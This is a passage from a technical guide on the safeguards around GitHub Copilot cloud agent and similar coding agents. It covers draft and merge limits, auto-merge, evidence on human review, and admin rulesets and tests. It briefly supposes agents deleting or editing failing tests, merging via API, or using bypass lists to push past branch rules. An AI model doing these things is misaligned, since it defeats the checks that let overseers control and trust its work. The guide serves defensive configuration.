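After Ben approves the invoice fix, someone still has to merge it into the shop's code. When Copilot works from an issue, it opens a draft pull request. GitHub doesn't let Copilot mark the draft as ready for review or merge it, so a person has to do both.

The draft limit and the merge limit are easy to confuse because nobody can merge a draft. When a person marks the pull request ready, only the draft limit ends. Copilot can't merge the invoice fix even if Ana has marked it ready, Ben has approved it and every test has passed.

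### What draft status blocks

According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request*, as of August 2026, a draft pull request can't be merged. GitHub also doesn't automatically ask code owners to review a draft. Otherwise a draft works much like any other pull request. Colleagues can read and comment on it, Copilot can push more commits, and someone with write access can approve the workflows. If the shop's hosting company publishes a preview of every branch, that includes the draft's branch.

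When a person opens a draft pull request, they are usually still working on it. Copilot can't remove the draft label when it finishes, so its pull request is still a draft when it asks Ana for a review. The label shows only that no person has taken the pull request out of draft yet. A team that hides drafts from its review list could overlook a finished fix for days.

Marking a pull request ready takes one click, and GitHub doesn't check whether the person has read the code. The shop could agree that whoever gave Copilot the task reads the code before marking it ready. This would be a team habit rather than a built-in limit, but it would give Ben a second reader with little extra work.

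### Whether both limits still hold

The ban on merging is well documented for late 2026, because in November GitHub repeated it in its guide for large customers. The evidence on drafts is older. In April, GitHub stated that Copilot couldn't mark its own pull requests ready, and Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* described them as "always in draft state". In June, GitHub still told users to expect a draft after assigning an issue. But in its July application card, GitHub didn't mention drafts among the safeguards it listed for the cloud agent.

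GitHub may have shortened the list without removing the draft limit. A team that depends on the limit can ask Copilot to mark a harmless pull request as ready for review in a test repository. If Copilot succeeds, the limit is gone. Losing it would matter much less than losing the merge ban, because a person would still have to decide to merge.

By April, GitHub had stopped requiring a pull request for every task, so "always" was already too strong. By June, Microsoft told users that the cloud agent "doesn't automatically create or merge a pull request". The two Microsoft pages seem to describe different ways of starting the agent, one from an issue and the other from the agents panel.

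The draft limit also doesn't help when Copilot works on someone else's pull request. If Ben's pull request is already marked ready for review and Ana mentions @copilot on it, Copilot adds its commits to a pull request that someone could merge right away.

### Merging without a person at the keyboard

A person can decide to merge a pull request well before the merge happens. On GitHub, someone can turn on auto-merge, and GitHub then merges the pull request once all required reviews and checks have passed. As of July 2026, this worked only in repositories that had enabled the feature, according to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*.

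GitHub has also added a feature called Agent Merge, which has two versions. As GitHub described it in November 2026, the cloud version starts when a user clicks "Watch and fix" on a pull request, and users can also have it start automatically on every pull request they create. Copilot then fixes failed workflows, resolves merge conflicts, or does both. The cloud version doesn't merge the pull request, but users can combine it with auto-merge.

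The other version is in the GitHub Copilot app, a desktop program for directing agents. In this version, Copilot can also respond to review comments, and it merges the pull request "as soon as GitHub allows". It works in the background and continues even if the user restarts the app.

The merge ban covers Copilot cloud agent but not every GitHub product named Copilot. According to GitHub's application card, users of the app can inspect the work before they turn on Agent Merge, but the card doesn't describe this as a requirement. The app must still satisfy the repository's own rules, such as required approvals.

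When auto-merge and "Watch and fix" are both on, GitHub can merge code that no person has read. Suppose Ana writes the invoice fix herself, opens a pull request, and turns on both features. Ben approves at noon. At one o'clock a test fails, and Copilot pushes a repair. The tests then pass, and GitHub merges the pull request, including Copilot's commit.

By default, this sequence should stop when Copilot pushes, because the workflows wait for someone to approve them. The shop might have switched that approval off to get test results sooner. It could still stop the merge by dismissing approvals when new commits arrive, or by requiring approval of the most recent push. If it has done neither, nothing blocks the merge. Each setting is reasonable on its own, so whoever chose one may not have thought about the others.

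If an administrator also lets approvals from Copilot code review count, the sequence may finish without Ben, and Ana would have made her last decision before the final version of the code existed.

### How other products divide the work

Companies differ in who opens the pull request, and this affects when a person first has a reason to read the code.

| Product | Who opens the pull request | What the agent does toward the merge | Date of documentation |
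|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent, from an issue | The agent, as a draft | Pushes commits, can't merge | June 2026 (draft), November 2026 (merging) |
| Copilot cloud agent, from the agents panel | The user, or the agent if asked | Pushes commits, can't merge | June and November 2026 |
| Agent Merge in the cloud | Someone has already opened it | Fixes workflows and conflicts, can be paired with auto-merge | November 2026 |
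| Agent Merge in the Copilot app | The user, or an agent the user asks | Fixes what blocks the merge, then merges | November 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex | The user, from a finished task | Writes the change | Undated |
| Claude Code on the web | The user | Pushes a branch and, with auto-fix on, further fixes | September and November 2026 |
| Cursor's Bugbot Autofix | Someone has already opened it | Proposes fixes, or pushes them if the user allows it | February 2026 |
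| GitLab Duo | GitLab records the user as the author | Pushes commits | November 2026 |

With Codex and Claude Code, the user can read the whole change before any colleague sees it. Copilot posts its drafts to the team's page, and the user first reads them there. Opening a pull request is a better prompt to read the code than marking a draft ready, because the user has to put their own name on the result, but a user in a hurry can do either without reading the code.

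Bugbot is Cursor's tool for finding problems in pull requests. According to *Bugbot Autofix*, it can start a cloud agent that tests a repair and posts a preview, which the user accepts with a comment. Users can instead let the agent push repairs to their branch "with no interaction required". Cursor reported in February 2026 that users merged over 35% of the repairs into their pull requests. They presumably rejected or ignored many of the others, but users who choose direct pushes can do so only after the repair is on their branch.

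Anthropic's proxy should prevent Claude from pushing a merge to main, but Claude could also try to merge the pull request through GitHub's API. If the proxy checks only which repository an API request is for, and the user has permission to merge, that request might succeed unless the rules on main block it.

GitLab Duo's service account has the Developer role, so it can merge only where a project lets Developers merge. A team using Jules or Devin can check in a test repository who opens the pull request, whether it is a draft, and whether the agent can merge it or turn on auto-merge.

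### What the merge limit assumes

GitHub's principle is that its agents shouldn't make irreversible changes unless a person is involved. A merge can have irreversible effects even though Git keeps the old version and a developer can undo the merge with a new commit. If the shop's website updates itself whenever main changes, the merged code may email a thousand wrong invoices before anyone notices, and undoing the merge won't recall them. A merge into a library that the shop releases twice a year is much easier to reverse.

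The merge limit keeps out a bad change only if a person makes the decision to merge, looks at the change first, and notices the fault. GitHub enforces only the first condition, and Agent Merge and auto-merge have already loosened it. Public repository records give partial evidence of whether people look at changes and what they find.

### Whether people look

Much of the research uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that AIDev's creators identified agents from their bot accounts, labels that the products add, and traces in the commits. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. Codex wrote almost two thirds of these, Copilot about 15%, and Claude Code about 1.4% (459).

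*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that about 61% of AI-generated pull requests have no recorded review, and another 23% were reviewed only by AI agents. People helped review the remaining 16%, usually alongside an agent.

These figures may overstate how often changes are merged unread. They include pull requests that nobody merged, so they don't give the share that entered a codebase without being read. As the study points out, a maintainer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. This is especially likely with Codex, because a developer can read the change there before opening the pull request and merging it, which leaves no record of a review on GitHub.

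*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) seems to contradict this. It also draws on AIDev, but uses only the 11,048 closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 61% of them. The researchers removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed and called the other 9,799 "human-reviewed", far more than the 5,350 with human participation in the other study. The 9,799 probably still included pull requests with no review at all. If so, the label means that a person decided whether to merge the code, but not necessarily that they read it.

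Projects also seem to merge agents' pull requests without review less often than they used to. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the rate fell from over 50% early in the study to about 12% by February 2026, while the rate for people's pull requests stayed near 14%. The researchers summarized each repository before combining them, so that a few enormous projects wouldn't dominate. A repository with ten pull requests can therefore influence the result as much as one with ten thousand, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that 88% of agents' pull requests now get a review.

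An increase in reviews also doesn't necessarily mean that people are reading more. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research by He and colleagues which found that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that use coding agents. If the 12% includes reviews by bots, some of the improvement may come from teams installing a bot.

In every month that *3100 Opinions* covers, the median time to merge was shorter for agents' pull requests than for people's. Developers may give agents the easier tasks, and someone who read the change before opening the pull request has little left to do afterwards, so the shorter times don't necessarily mean that reviewers are careless. The median also leaves out pull requests that nobody merged, some of which may have waited for weeks.

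AIDev also contains 6,618 pull requests by human developers, but according to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), it doesn't include their comments, reviews or commits, so researchers who want to compare agents with people have to collect these themselves. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev also doesn't distinguish an agent that worked autonomously from one that a developer called in. The difference matters to a reviewer because when a developer called in the agent, at least one person probably knows what the change is for.

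All these studies use public repositories, and the AIDev studies mostly describe agents as they were in 2025. A bank that requires approvals on every branch will have many more recorded reviews, though those reviews could still be quick.

A team can't assume that whoever merges an agent's pull request has read the code. Many maintainers clearly do read it, but a large share of pull requests contain no evidence of review. A team that wants every change read should therefore require an approval before merging.

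### Whether looking finds the fault

Maintainers reject many of the pull requests that agents write. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes several studies of this. Li and colleagues found that maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular repositories. Watanabe and colleagues found that maintainers also accepted Claude Code's pull requests less often than other pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. The second comparison is fairer because it reduces the chance that the agents simply had less skilled users.

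A rejection doesn't always mean that a reviewer found a fault. Ehsani and colleagues read rejected pull requests by hand and attributed most of the rejections to reviewers abandoning them, to duplicates, and to failing builds or tests. Reviewers may never have formed a view of the abandoned code, and automated checks found the build and test failures. Hindi and colleagues used a language model to sort rejections by cause. Among rejected pull requests with review comments, the most common problem was code that didn't work properly, so reviewers who comment catch real faults. But most of the rejected pull requests had no comments on particular lines of code.

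None of this measures the faults that reviewers miss, because pull requests with those faults get merged. Suppose the shop's old orders store dates as plain text, some in British format and some in American. Copilot's fix handles new orders correctly but misreads some of the old ones. Ben reads every line and finds nothing wrong, because the mistake is only visible when the code is checked against the old data, which isn't in the pull request. A better reviewer might have asked about old orders, but spending more time on the same lines wouldn't necessarily have helped.

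There is some evidence from companies that the overall effect isn't disastrous. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, describes a preliminary study in which the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton analyzed its data on 100,000 software engineers at 500 companies. AI tools made coding faster, and code quality didn't seem to suffer, although business results hadn't caught up. Quality would probably have fallen if reviewers had been letting through many more serious faults. But the study covers AI coding tools in general, and an engineer who accepts suggestions while typing has read more of the code than one who merges a cloud agent's work.

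Selvanayagam and Ghaleb proposed testing AI reviewers with planted defects. The same test would measure what share of the faults in agents' code human reviewers catch. Without such a test, the evidence shows at most that human review catches some unknown share of them.

### When the click becomes a formality

One objection to the merge limit is that people will stop reading pull requests as the number grows. A reviewer who reads Copilot's first five closely and finds nothing wrong may merge the fiftieth without reading it. GitHub's application card warns of this kind of overreliance and notes that mistakes in AI output can be hard to detect.

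Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) reported in October that agents now start 40% of pull requests on GitHub. According to GitHub's monthly figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share was 17% in March, and agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in six months. Many of them will be in personal projects where nobody expected a review, but the number of experienced reviewers can't have doubled.

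In a study of over 100,000 GitHub developers, researchers from MIT and the Wharton School found that agents that write code alongside a developer led to 65% more pull requests but only 20% more software releases, IT Brew reported in June 2026. The researchers attributed the gap to "human bottlenecks". Cloud agents could widen it, because one developer can start ten of them and leave them running.

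A review bottleneck at least suggests that people are still holding some work back. The danger is that a team will clear it by approving faster. Teams can make changes easier to read or reduce the amount of reading, though none of these methods guarantees that the person who merges has understood the change.

A reviewer can understand 50 lines more easily than 2,000. In October 2026, GitHub released stacked pull requests, which split a large change into several small ones that build on each other. The shop could put a new date function in one pull request, use it on British invoices in the next, and convert old orders in a third. Ben could then give most of his attention to the old orders. Since Copilot opens only one pull request per task, Ana would have to plan the split herself and give Copilot each part as a separate task.

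GitHub's *Stacked pull requests generally available* (2026) reports that repositories using stacks have merged 9% more code than their peers since the preview began in July, and that time to merge improved by 5% among the busiest users. These figures measure speed and don't show that reviewers find more faults in small changes. Teams that adopt a new tool early may also differ from others in many ways.

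The academic evidence has the same gap. Destefanis and colleagues, whose work is also summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that larger pull requests were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. Small changes might be merged more often because they are better, or because reviewers review them less carefully. They are still worth asking for because they make careful reading possible and are easier to undo.

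**Automatic checks before review.** Copilot checks its own code for security problems before it finishes a pull request, and tries to fix what it finds. As of April 2026, it used three of GitHub's tools:

- CodeQL analyzes the code for patterns that can make it vulnerable, such as putting a customer's input straight into a database command.
- The dependency check from section 2 looks up newly added libraries.
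- Secret scanning looks for passwords and keys that the agent has written into the code.

These checks don't require a paid security license, and the session log shows what they found and how Copilot responded. In June 2026, GitHub extended them to other companies' agents that work directly in its repositories, including Claude and Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The extension doesn't appear to cover Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's machines.

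The checks spare Ben some tedious work. He is unlikely to remember which of a hundred library versions has a known flaw, but a database lookup can find it easily. None of the tools would detect that an invoice shows the wrong month, because that isn't a security flaw. The checks can do harm if Ben takes a clean result to mean that the change is correct. Administrators can also turn off individual tools, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that all of them ran.

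GitHub now also lets administrators block a merge if test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, falls below a set level. This would keep an agent's deletion of a failing test from being merged, if the deletion lowered coverage enough. An agent could still edit the test to expect the wrong date, since the test would run the same code and coverage wouldn't fall.

The most direct remedy is to stop agents from opening more pull requests than people can read. Bertram (2026), in *Copilot Agent Mode vs. Cloud Agent*, advises teams to check that their reviewers can take on one more pull request before giving an agent a long list of tasks.

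If Ben and Carla can each spend an hour a day on reviews, and a careful review takes 20 minutes, they can handle six pull requests a day. If the shop's developers have Copilot open ten a day, the queue grows by 20 in a five-day week. The shop can then give Copilot less work, give Ben and Carla more time for reviews, or accept less careful reviews. Without a cap, it will probably end up with less careful reviews without having decided to accept them.

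GitHub has introduced pull request limits to help maintainers manage the volume of contributions. Before relying on one, the shop should test whether it counts Copilot's pull requests, since the volume may come from the shop's own developers rather than outside contributors. The shop can also set its own cap, for example by agreeing that nobody starts a new Copilot task while three of their earlier ones are waiting for review. Each developer can check this by searching for `author:@me`, which now also finds pull requests that Copilot opened on their behalf.

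A cap removes some of the speed that makes agents attractive. The slowdown is easier to accept for billing code than for spelling corrections, so the shop might set a low cap for the invoice repository and none for its documentation.

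## How administrators configure the limits

GitHub splits the settings for Copilot cloud agent across three levels: repository, organization and enterprise. A repository can belong to an organization, which is a shared account for a team or company, and a large company can group its organizations into an enterprise.

Suppose a retail group buys the online shop. The group's enterprise now contains two organizations: "Shop", where Ana, Ben and Carla keep their repositories, and "Labs", which builds experimental tools.

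### Which level decides

The enterprise's owner first chooses whether to turn the agent on for every organization, turn it off for every organization, turn it on for selected ones, or let each organization decide, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot cloud agent management*, an undated reference page. An organization can't override any of the first three choices, according to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*, also undated. If the retail group leaves the decision to its organizations, Shop's owner can allow the agent in all of Shop's repositories, in selected ones, or in none.

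Since April 2026, enterprises have been able to select which organizations can use the agent. GitHub's *Enable Copilot cloud agent via custom properties* (2026) explains that they can do this by name or by custom property, a label such as the department an organization belongs to. GitHub checks the label only once, when someone configures the policy. If the enterprise later relabels an organization because it has started to handle card data, that organization keeps the agent until somebody removes it by hand.

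In its June 2026 governance guide, GitHub advises most enterprises to let each organization decide whether to use the agent, and to start with a pilot group. But under that setting, the pilot stays limited only if the other organizations choose to wait. Administrators can enforce the limit by enabling the agent only for the pilot organizations.

Repository administrators control several settings that are important for security, including whether workflows wait for approval (section 4) and which outside tools Copilot can use. Higher levels can lock some of these. For example, an organization can force the agent's firewall on so that no repository can disable it. For workflow approval, however, GitHub did no more in November 2026 than advise enterprise owners to tell repository administrators which setting they prefer. An enterprise that cares about this setting should therefore choose its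 repository administrators carefully.

### Licences and repositories

Most Copilot policies apply to people through their licences rather than to the organization's code, which can surprise administrators.

Suppose Carla has a Copilot licence from both Labs and Shop, and only Labs allows the agent. According to GitHub's undated page on conflicting policies, the least restrictive policy applies to the cloud agent, so Carla gets it "everywhere". That apparently includes Shop's code, unless Shop has also excluded its repositories. If her licences came from two separate enterprises, the most restrictive policy would usually apply instead.

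Shop's policy does not cover a contractor who pays for a personal Copilot plan. Enterprises have a separate switch, described in GitHub's *Blocking agentic features in your enterprise*, that blocks the agent in every repository the enterprise owns, including for people who get Copilot from a personal plan or another company. Enterprise owners can use it, and so can AI managers, who manage AI settings on the owners' behalf.

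The switch covers all the enterprise's repositories, so administrators can't use it to protect only some of them, such as those containing payment code. GitHub lets organization owners block the agent from individual repositories, and users can turn it off for their personal repositories in their own settings.

"Let organizations decide" doesn't cover employees who get a licence directly from the enterprise rather than through an organization. As of October 2026, a separate GitHub setting, "Policies for enterprise-assigned users", determined whether they got the feature.

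### What happens if nobody chooses

In September 2026, GitHub still described the agent as off for Copilot Business and Enterprise customers until an administrator turned it on. It was on for people with the individual paid plans (Pro, Pro+ and Max). Once on, it worked in every repository that an administrator hadn't excluded.

GitHub has been moving away from cautious defaults. In November 2025, it fixed a bug so that a Copilot feature stayed off in an enterprise's organizations if the enterprise left its policy unconfigured (GitHub, 2025). In August 2026, GitHub announced that the planned merger of the cloud agent with Copilot Chat would bring a single policy, on by default after launch.

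Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) describes a broader change that GitHub then announced in September. From 22 October, finished features that nobody had configured would turn on for Business and Enterprise customers unless an administrator chose a different default. Features in preview would stay off. The announcement names the policies for Copilot code review and MCP servers, but not the one for the cloud agent.

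It isn't clear whether a cloud agent policy that no one has set still means "off". GitHub's November guide is written for enterprises "preparing to enable" the agent, which suggests that some still had to turn it on. On 25 October, three days after the change was due, GitHub still wrote that the new default for features would "become active soon". Choosing a setting explicitly is sensible because the October change preserves explicit choices.

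Because of the merger, a company that turns the agent off by opting out of the combined product also loses Copilot Chat on GitHub's website and mobile app. If the retail group wants Chat but no agent, it may have to leave the policy on, exclude its repositories from the agent, and test whether Chat still answers questions about them.

### Fixed, adjustable and added controls

This table sorts the main controls by who can change them. "Fixed" means that customers cannot change the limit, though GitHub can, as it did with the branch limit in March 2026.

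| Control | Kind | Level | Role needed | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access needed to start a task by hand | Fixed | None | None | July 2026 |
| Pushes to one branch per session | Fixed | None | None | July 2026 |
| No merging or pushing to the default branch | Fixed | None | None | November 2026 |
| Requester's approval doesn't count | Fixed | None | None | September 2026 |
| Who can use the agent | Adjustable | Enterprise, organization | Enterprise owner or AI manager, organization owner | September 2026 |
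| Which repositories it can work in | Adjustable | Organization | Organization owner | September 2026 |
| Whether automations can run | Adjustable | Organization | Organization owner | September 2026 |
| Firewall | Adjustable | Organization, repository | Administrator at that level | June 2026 |
| Approval before workflows run | Adjustable | Repository | Repository administrator | November 2026 |
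| Validation tools | Adjustable | Repository | Repository administrator | March 2026 |
| Approvals by Copilot code review | Adjustable | All three | Administrator at that level | September 2026 |
| Rulesets | Added | Organization, repository | Organization owner, repository administrator | November 2026 |
| Secrets for the agent | Added | Organization, repository | Administrator at that level | November 2026 |
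| Extra MCP servers | Added | Repository | Repository administrator | Undated |

Customers can't loosen the fixed limits, but code must be reviewed or tested only if they add rulesets that require it.

### Rulesets for repositories with agents

In its governance guide, GitHub calls the agent's built-in protections a baseline and says they are "not sufficient on their own". Rulesets apply to people as well as Copilot, so an organization doesn't need to detect which code an agent wrote.

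The simplest addition is a required check, which blocks a merge until a chosen workflow has passed. It prevents the problem in section 4, where someone could merge the invoice fix without clicking the button that starts its tests.

A ruleset can also make merging depend on code scanning results, whoever wrote the last commit. Copilot's own CodeQL check is optional and doesn't cover code that Ben adds to the branch himself.

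Code-owner review is most useful for files that change how agents and workflows behave. A bad line in the invoice code affects invoices, but a bad line in an agent's instructions can affect every later session. In Shop's repositories, the CODEOWNERS file could contain these lines:

```
/.github/    @shop/security
AGENTS.md    @shop/security
CLAUDE.md    @shop/security
REVIEW.md    @shop/security
SKILL.md     @shop/security
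mcp.json     @shop/security
.mcp.json    @shop/security
```

The first line covers the workflow files, Copilot's main instruction file and `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, which prepares the agent's machine before the agent starts. It also covers the CODEOWNERS file if the shop keeps it in that folder. GitHub doesn't enforce the lines until the shop turns on the rule "Require review from Code Owners". GitHub reads the owners from the branch that the pull request would merge into, so an agent can't avoid the review by removing an owner in the same pull request.

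The last two lines cover files that tell agents which MCP servers to use. GitHub notes that rulesets on these files don't control Copilot cloud agent, because it gets its servers from the repository's settings page. The list of approved servers that an enterprise can publish doesn't apply to the agent either.

A repository administrator can give Copilot a new tool without opening a pull request or involving anyone else. GitHub warns that Copilot then uses the tool without asking for approval. Enterprises can still block MCP servers, but an administrator who never set that policy should check it, because it is one of the two policies GitHub named in its October change.

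GitHub has begun to add central controls that may help. In July, it extended its managed settings file, in which an enterprise can list permitted plugins, to the cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). In November, GitHub added a setting that makes plugins the only source of MCP servers and other customizations, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. A company that wants to use this setting to close the gap would need to test whether it stops a repository administrator from adding a server for the cloud agent.

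**Choosing where the rules apply.** Custom properties can also label repositories. Shop's owner could add the label "agents" to every repository where Copilot works and write one organization ruleset for that label. Allowing Copilot in a new repository doesn't add the label, so if the owner forgets it, Copilot can start work there without the extra rules. Occasionally comparing the list of repositories that allow Copilot with the list of labeled ones would reveal any that were missed.

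### Rules that block the agent

Some existing rules stop Copilot from working at all. Copilot can sign its commits, but GitHub warns that Copilot may not be able to follow other rules about commit metadata, such as the author's email address or the format of the message. If Shop accepts commits only from email addresses at its own domain, GitHub rejects Copilot's first push because Copilot has its own account and address.

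The shop can change the address rule or add Copilot to the ruleset's bypass list, which exempts Copilot from every rule in that ruleset. If the same ruleset also protects the staging branch from direct pushes, Copilot could then push straight to the test site, as in section 3.

It is safer to move the address rule into its own ruleset and exempt Copilot only from that ruleset. In its governance guide, GitHub advises against exempting agents from existing checks, but an address rule mostly identifies who wrote a commit, and Copilot's signature already does that.

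The shop should also keep people off the exemption list where it can, because agents that act as their users probably share their exemptions (section 3).

### Claude and Codex on GitHub

GitHub lets customers run Claude and Codex inside its site as "partner agents" next to Copilot. GitHub says they share Copilot's security protections but doesn't list which ones, so a team should test whether the requester rule (section 5) applies to each agent before relying on it.

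Each agent has its own on/off switch, so turning Copilot off doesn't turn off Claude or Codex. But they share one choice of repositories. According to GitHub's undated page for organization owners, partner agents can work in the same repositories as Copilot cloud agent. An organization therefore can't use this setting to limit Claude to the documentation and Copilot to the internal tools.

These settings don't control the products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell directly. If Shop excludes its payment code from Copilot, developers may still be able to open it in Claude Code on the web or in Codex through ChatGPT. Each has its own administrators and settings.

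**Codex.** Two people may need to agree before Codex can work on a repository. According to OpenAI's undated setup guide, a ChatGPT workspace administrator turns on the GitHub connector and lets members use Codex in the cloud. Someone then chooses which repositories the connector can reach, and a GitHub administrator may have to approve the choice. The installation page lists the permissions the app requests, and whoever approves it should read them.

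The workspace administrator can give cloud access only to certain groups, and can separately control who uses Codex on their own computers. For example, Shop could let Ana and Ben start cloud tasks while Carla uses Codex only on her laptop. Another role lets chosen members edit and delete the environments in which tasks run. An administrator can also let users turn on internet access, which users can restrict to certain sites and types of request.

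**Claude Code.** Owners and administrators on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can create shared environments, each with its own level of internet access. According to Anthropic's undated documentation, members see these in their menus alongside the environments they create themselves. Creating a shared environment with no internet access therefore doesn't prevent a member from choosing a personal one with full access.

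Server-managed settings are stronger, because Claude Code fetches them from Anthropic at the start of each cloud session. Claude settings distributed to employees' laptops don't reach cloud sessions, so a company that uses them should move them to server-managed settings. With internet access off, Claude can still use any connectors the user has turned on, because connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

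**GitLab Duo.** GitLab's closest equivalent to a list of permitted repositories is the list of projects that the agent's service account belongs to. An administrator can keep the agent out of a payment project by not adding the account to it. In projects the account belongs to, the agent has at most a Developer's permissions (section 2).

### Cloud sandbox or GitHub Actions

As of November 2026, Copilot could run in a cloud sandbox or on a GitHub Actions machine. GitHub's guide from that month lists differences in the machine but none in the branch, approval or merge limits.

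A sandbox starts faster and lets users resume their sessions. GitHub Actions gives the company more control, including setup steps, access to a private network and the option to use its own machines. Copilot receives its designated secrets in both, but it receives its designated variables, which hold settings that aren't secret, only on GitHub Actions. A task that relies on one of these variables may therefore fail in a sandbox.

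The workflows that test Copilot's pull request run on GitHub Actions even if Copilot wrote the code in a sandbox, and by default they still wait for approval.

The enterprise's default permissions for `GITHUB_TOKEN` apply to the setup steps that run before Copilot starts, but not to the token Copilot uses in its sessions. A developer can raise these permissions in the setup file, which is another reason for a code owner to review that file.

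GitHub recommends running Copilot on GitHub's machines because each session gets a fresh one. A company that needs Copilot to reach its private network may have to use its own machines, and should then delete each one after a single session. An organization owner can require all repositories to use a particular group of machines, so that a team can't run Copilot on an old server that keeps files between sessions.

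### Settings for three repositories

Suppose Shop has three repositories. "Docs" contains help pages for customers. "Stock" is a tool employees use to look up what is in the warehouse, and its tests need the password for a test database. "Payments" charges customers' cards.

Shop's owner starts with a few organization-wide settings, allowing Copilot only in selected repositories so that new ones don't get the agent automatically. The owner locks the firewall on because none of the three needs open internet access for the agent, and turns automations off because only their creators can see them. Partner agents stay off until someone has tested them.

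| Setting | Docs | Stock | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Approval before workflows run | Off | On | On |
| Validation tools | All except CodeQL | All | All |
| Required approvals | One | One | Two |
| Copilot's approval counts | For most help pages | No | No |
| Code owners | Instruction and workflow files, refund policy | Instruction and workflow files | Everything |
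| Required checks | Links work | Tests, code scanning | Tests, code scanning |
| Extra MCP servers | None | None | None |

In the docs repository, Copilot mostly corrects spelling and updates screenshots, and a mistake is easy to undo. The workflows only check links, so they can run without approval once the shop has checked the repository's secrets, token and branch rules as in section 4. CodeQL has no code to analyze, so it only slows Copilot down. Secret scanning stays on because somebody might paste a real key into an example.

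Ana can merge her own spelling correction with only Copilot's approval. But a wrong number in the refund policy could cost the shop money, so the shop removes that page from the paths Copilot may approve and makes Ben the page's code owner. It also removes the instruction files from those paths.

**Stock.** Copilot is useful here, and a fault would inconvenience employees before customers. But an altered test could leak the database password, so a person has to approve each workflow run. A person also has to approve each merge, because the stock tool affects what the shop orders from suppliers. These checks slow down small changes. The shop could turn off the workflow approval later if it moves the password into an environment that only the main branch can use.

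Shop excludes the Payments repository because a single bad merge could charge thousands of cards twice, and nobody knows how often reviewers miss faults in agents' code. This means the developers lose Copilot's help with dull work such as library updates. Another team might reasonably allow the agent under the same strict rules, and Shop can reconsider after watching Copilot work on Stock for a few months.

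Shop needs the strict rules even without Copilot, because Ana could write a payment change with Claude Code on the web and GitHub would treat it as hers. For the same reason, Shop leaves Payments out of the ChatGPT connector and keeps the card processor's key in an environment that only the main branch can use. It also dismisses approvals when new commits arrive, requires approval of the latest push, and keeps the bypass list empty.

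Requiring two approvals would involve Ana, Ben and Carla in every payment change, so work would stop whenever one of them was on holiday. The retail group solves this by giving one of its security engineers write access. It keeps workflow approval on in case someone later removes the exclusion without considering the other settings.

### Checking that the settings work

An administrator can read many of the settings through GitHub's API, which is quicker than opening the settings pages of a hundred repositories. At the organization level, one request returns whether Copilot may work in `all`, `selected` or `none` of the repositories, and another lists the selected ones. For Shop, the list should contain Docs and Stock. These requests need only a token with read access to the settings.

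A third request returns a single repository's settings for MCP servers, validation tools, workflow approval and the firewall, according to *REST API endpoints for Copilot cloud agent repository management*. The field `require_actions_workflow_approval` is `true` by default, so Shop should find `false` for Docs and `true` for Stock. A script could compare the responses with the expected values every night. These requests were still in preview when GitHub documented them, so the script should also report an error if a field disappears.

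The script would detect a loosened setting the next morning, but an alert from the audit log can be faster. In its governance guide, GitHub suggests watching for changes to MCP policies, whose log events begin with `copilot.mcp_`, and for changes to environments, which could alter the secrets an agent can use. It also suggests alerts for when an agent changes workflow files or instructions. For those, the shop also needs the notifications GitHub sends about each push.

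For rulesets, GitHub suggests looking for `repository_ruleset` events that an agent caused. Shop should also watch for events that people cause. If Carla adds Copilot to a bypass list, the log records her as the actor, so a filter for agents would miss the change.

Neither method shows whether the limits hold in practice, so the last check is a harmless trial task. Ana can run one in Stock:

1. She adds a spelling mistake to a text file, opens an issue about it and assigns the issue to Copilot. According to GitHub's undated troubleshooting page, Copilot should react with an eyes emoji and then open a draft pull request.
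2. She checks that the commits are on a new "copilot/" branch and that the workflows are waiting for approval.
3. She has someone without write access mention @copilot on the pull request. Copilot shouldn't respond.
4. She asks Copilot to fetch a page from a site that the firewall doesn't allow. If Copilot tries, a warning should appear on the pull request with the blocked address and the command. If there is no warning, Copilot may simply not have tried, and the session log should show which.
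5. She starts the workflows, marks the pull request ready and approves it. GitHub should still refuse to merge it until Ben approves.

Ana needs to do step 5 from an account that can't override the approval rule. If she ran the trial on GitHub Actions, she should repeat it in a sandbox. She should also repeat it after any large change to the product.

Payments needs a different test. Ana, who has just used Copilot in Stock, opens an issue in Payments and checks that Copilot is not in the list of possible assignees. The contractor with a personal Copilot plan then does the same, because a policy that covers only the company's own licences would stop Ana but not the contractor.
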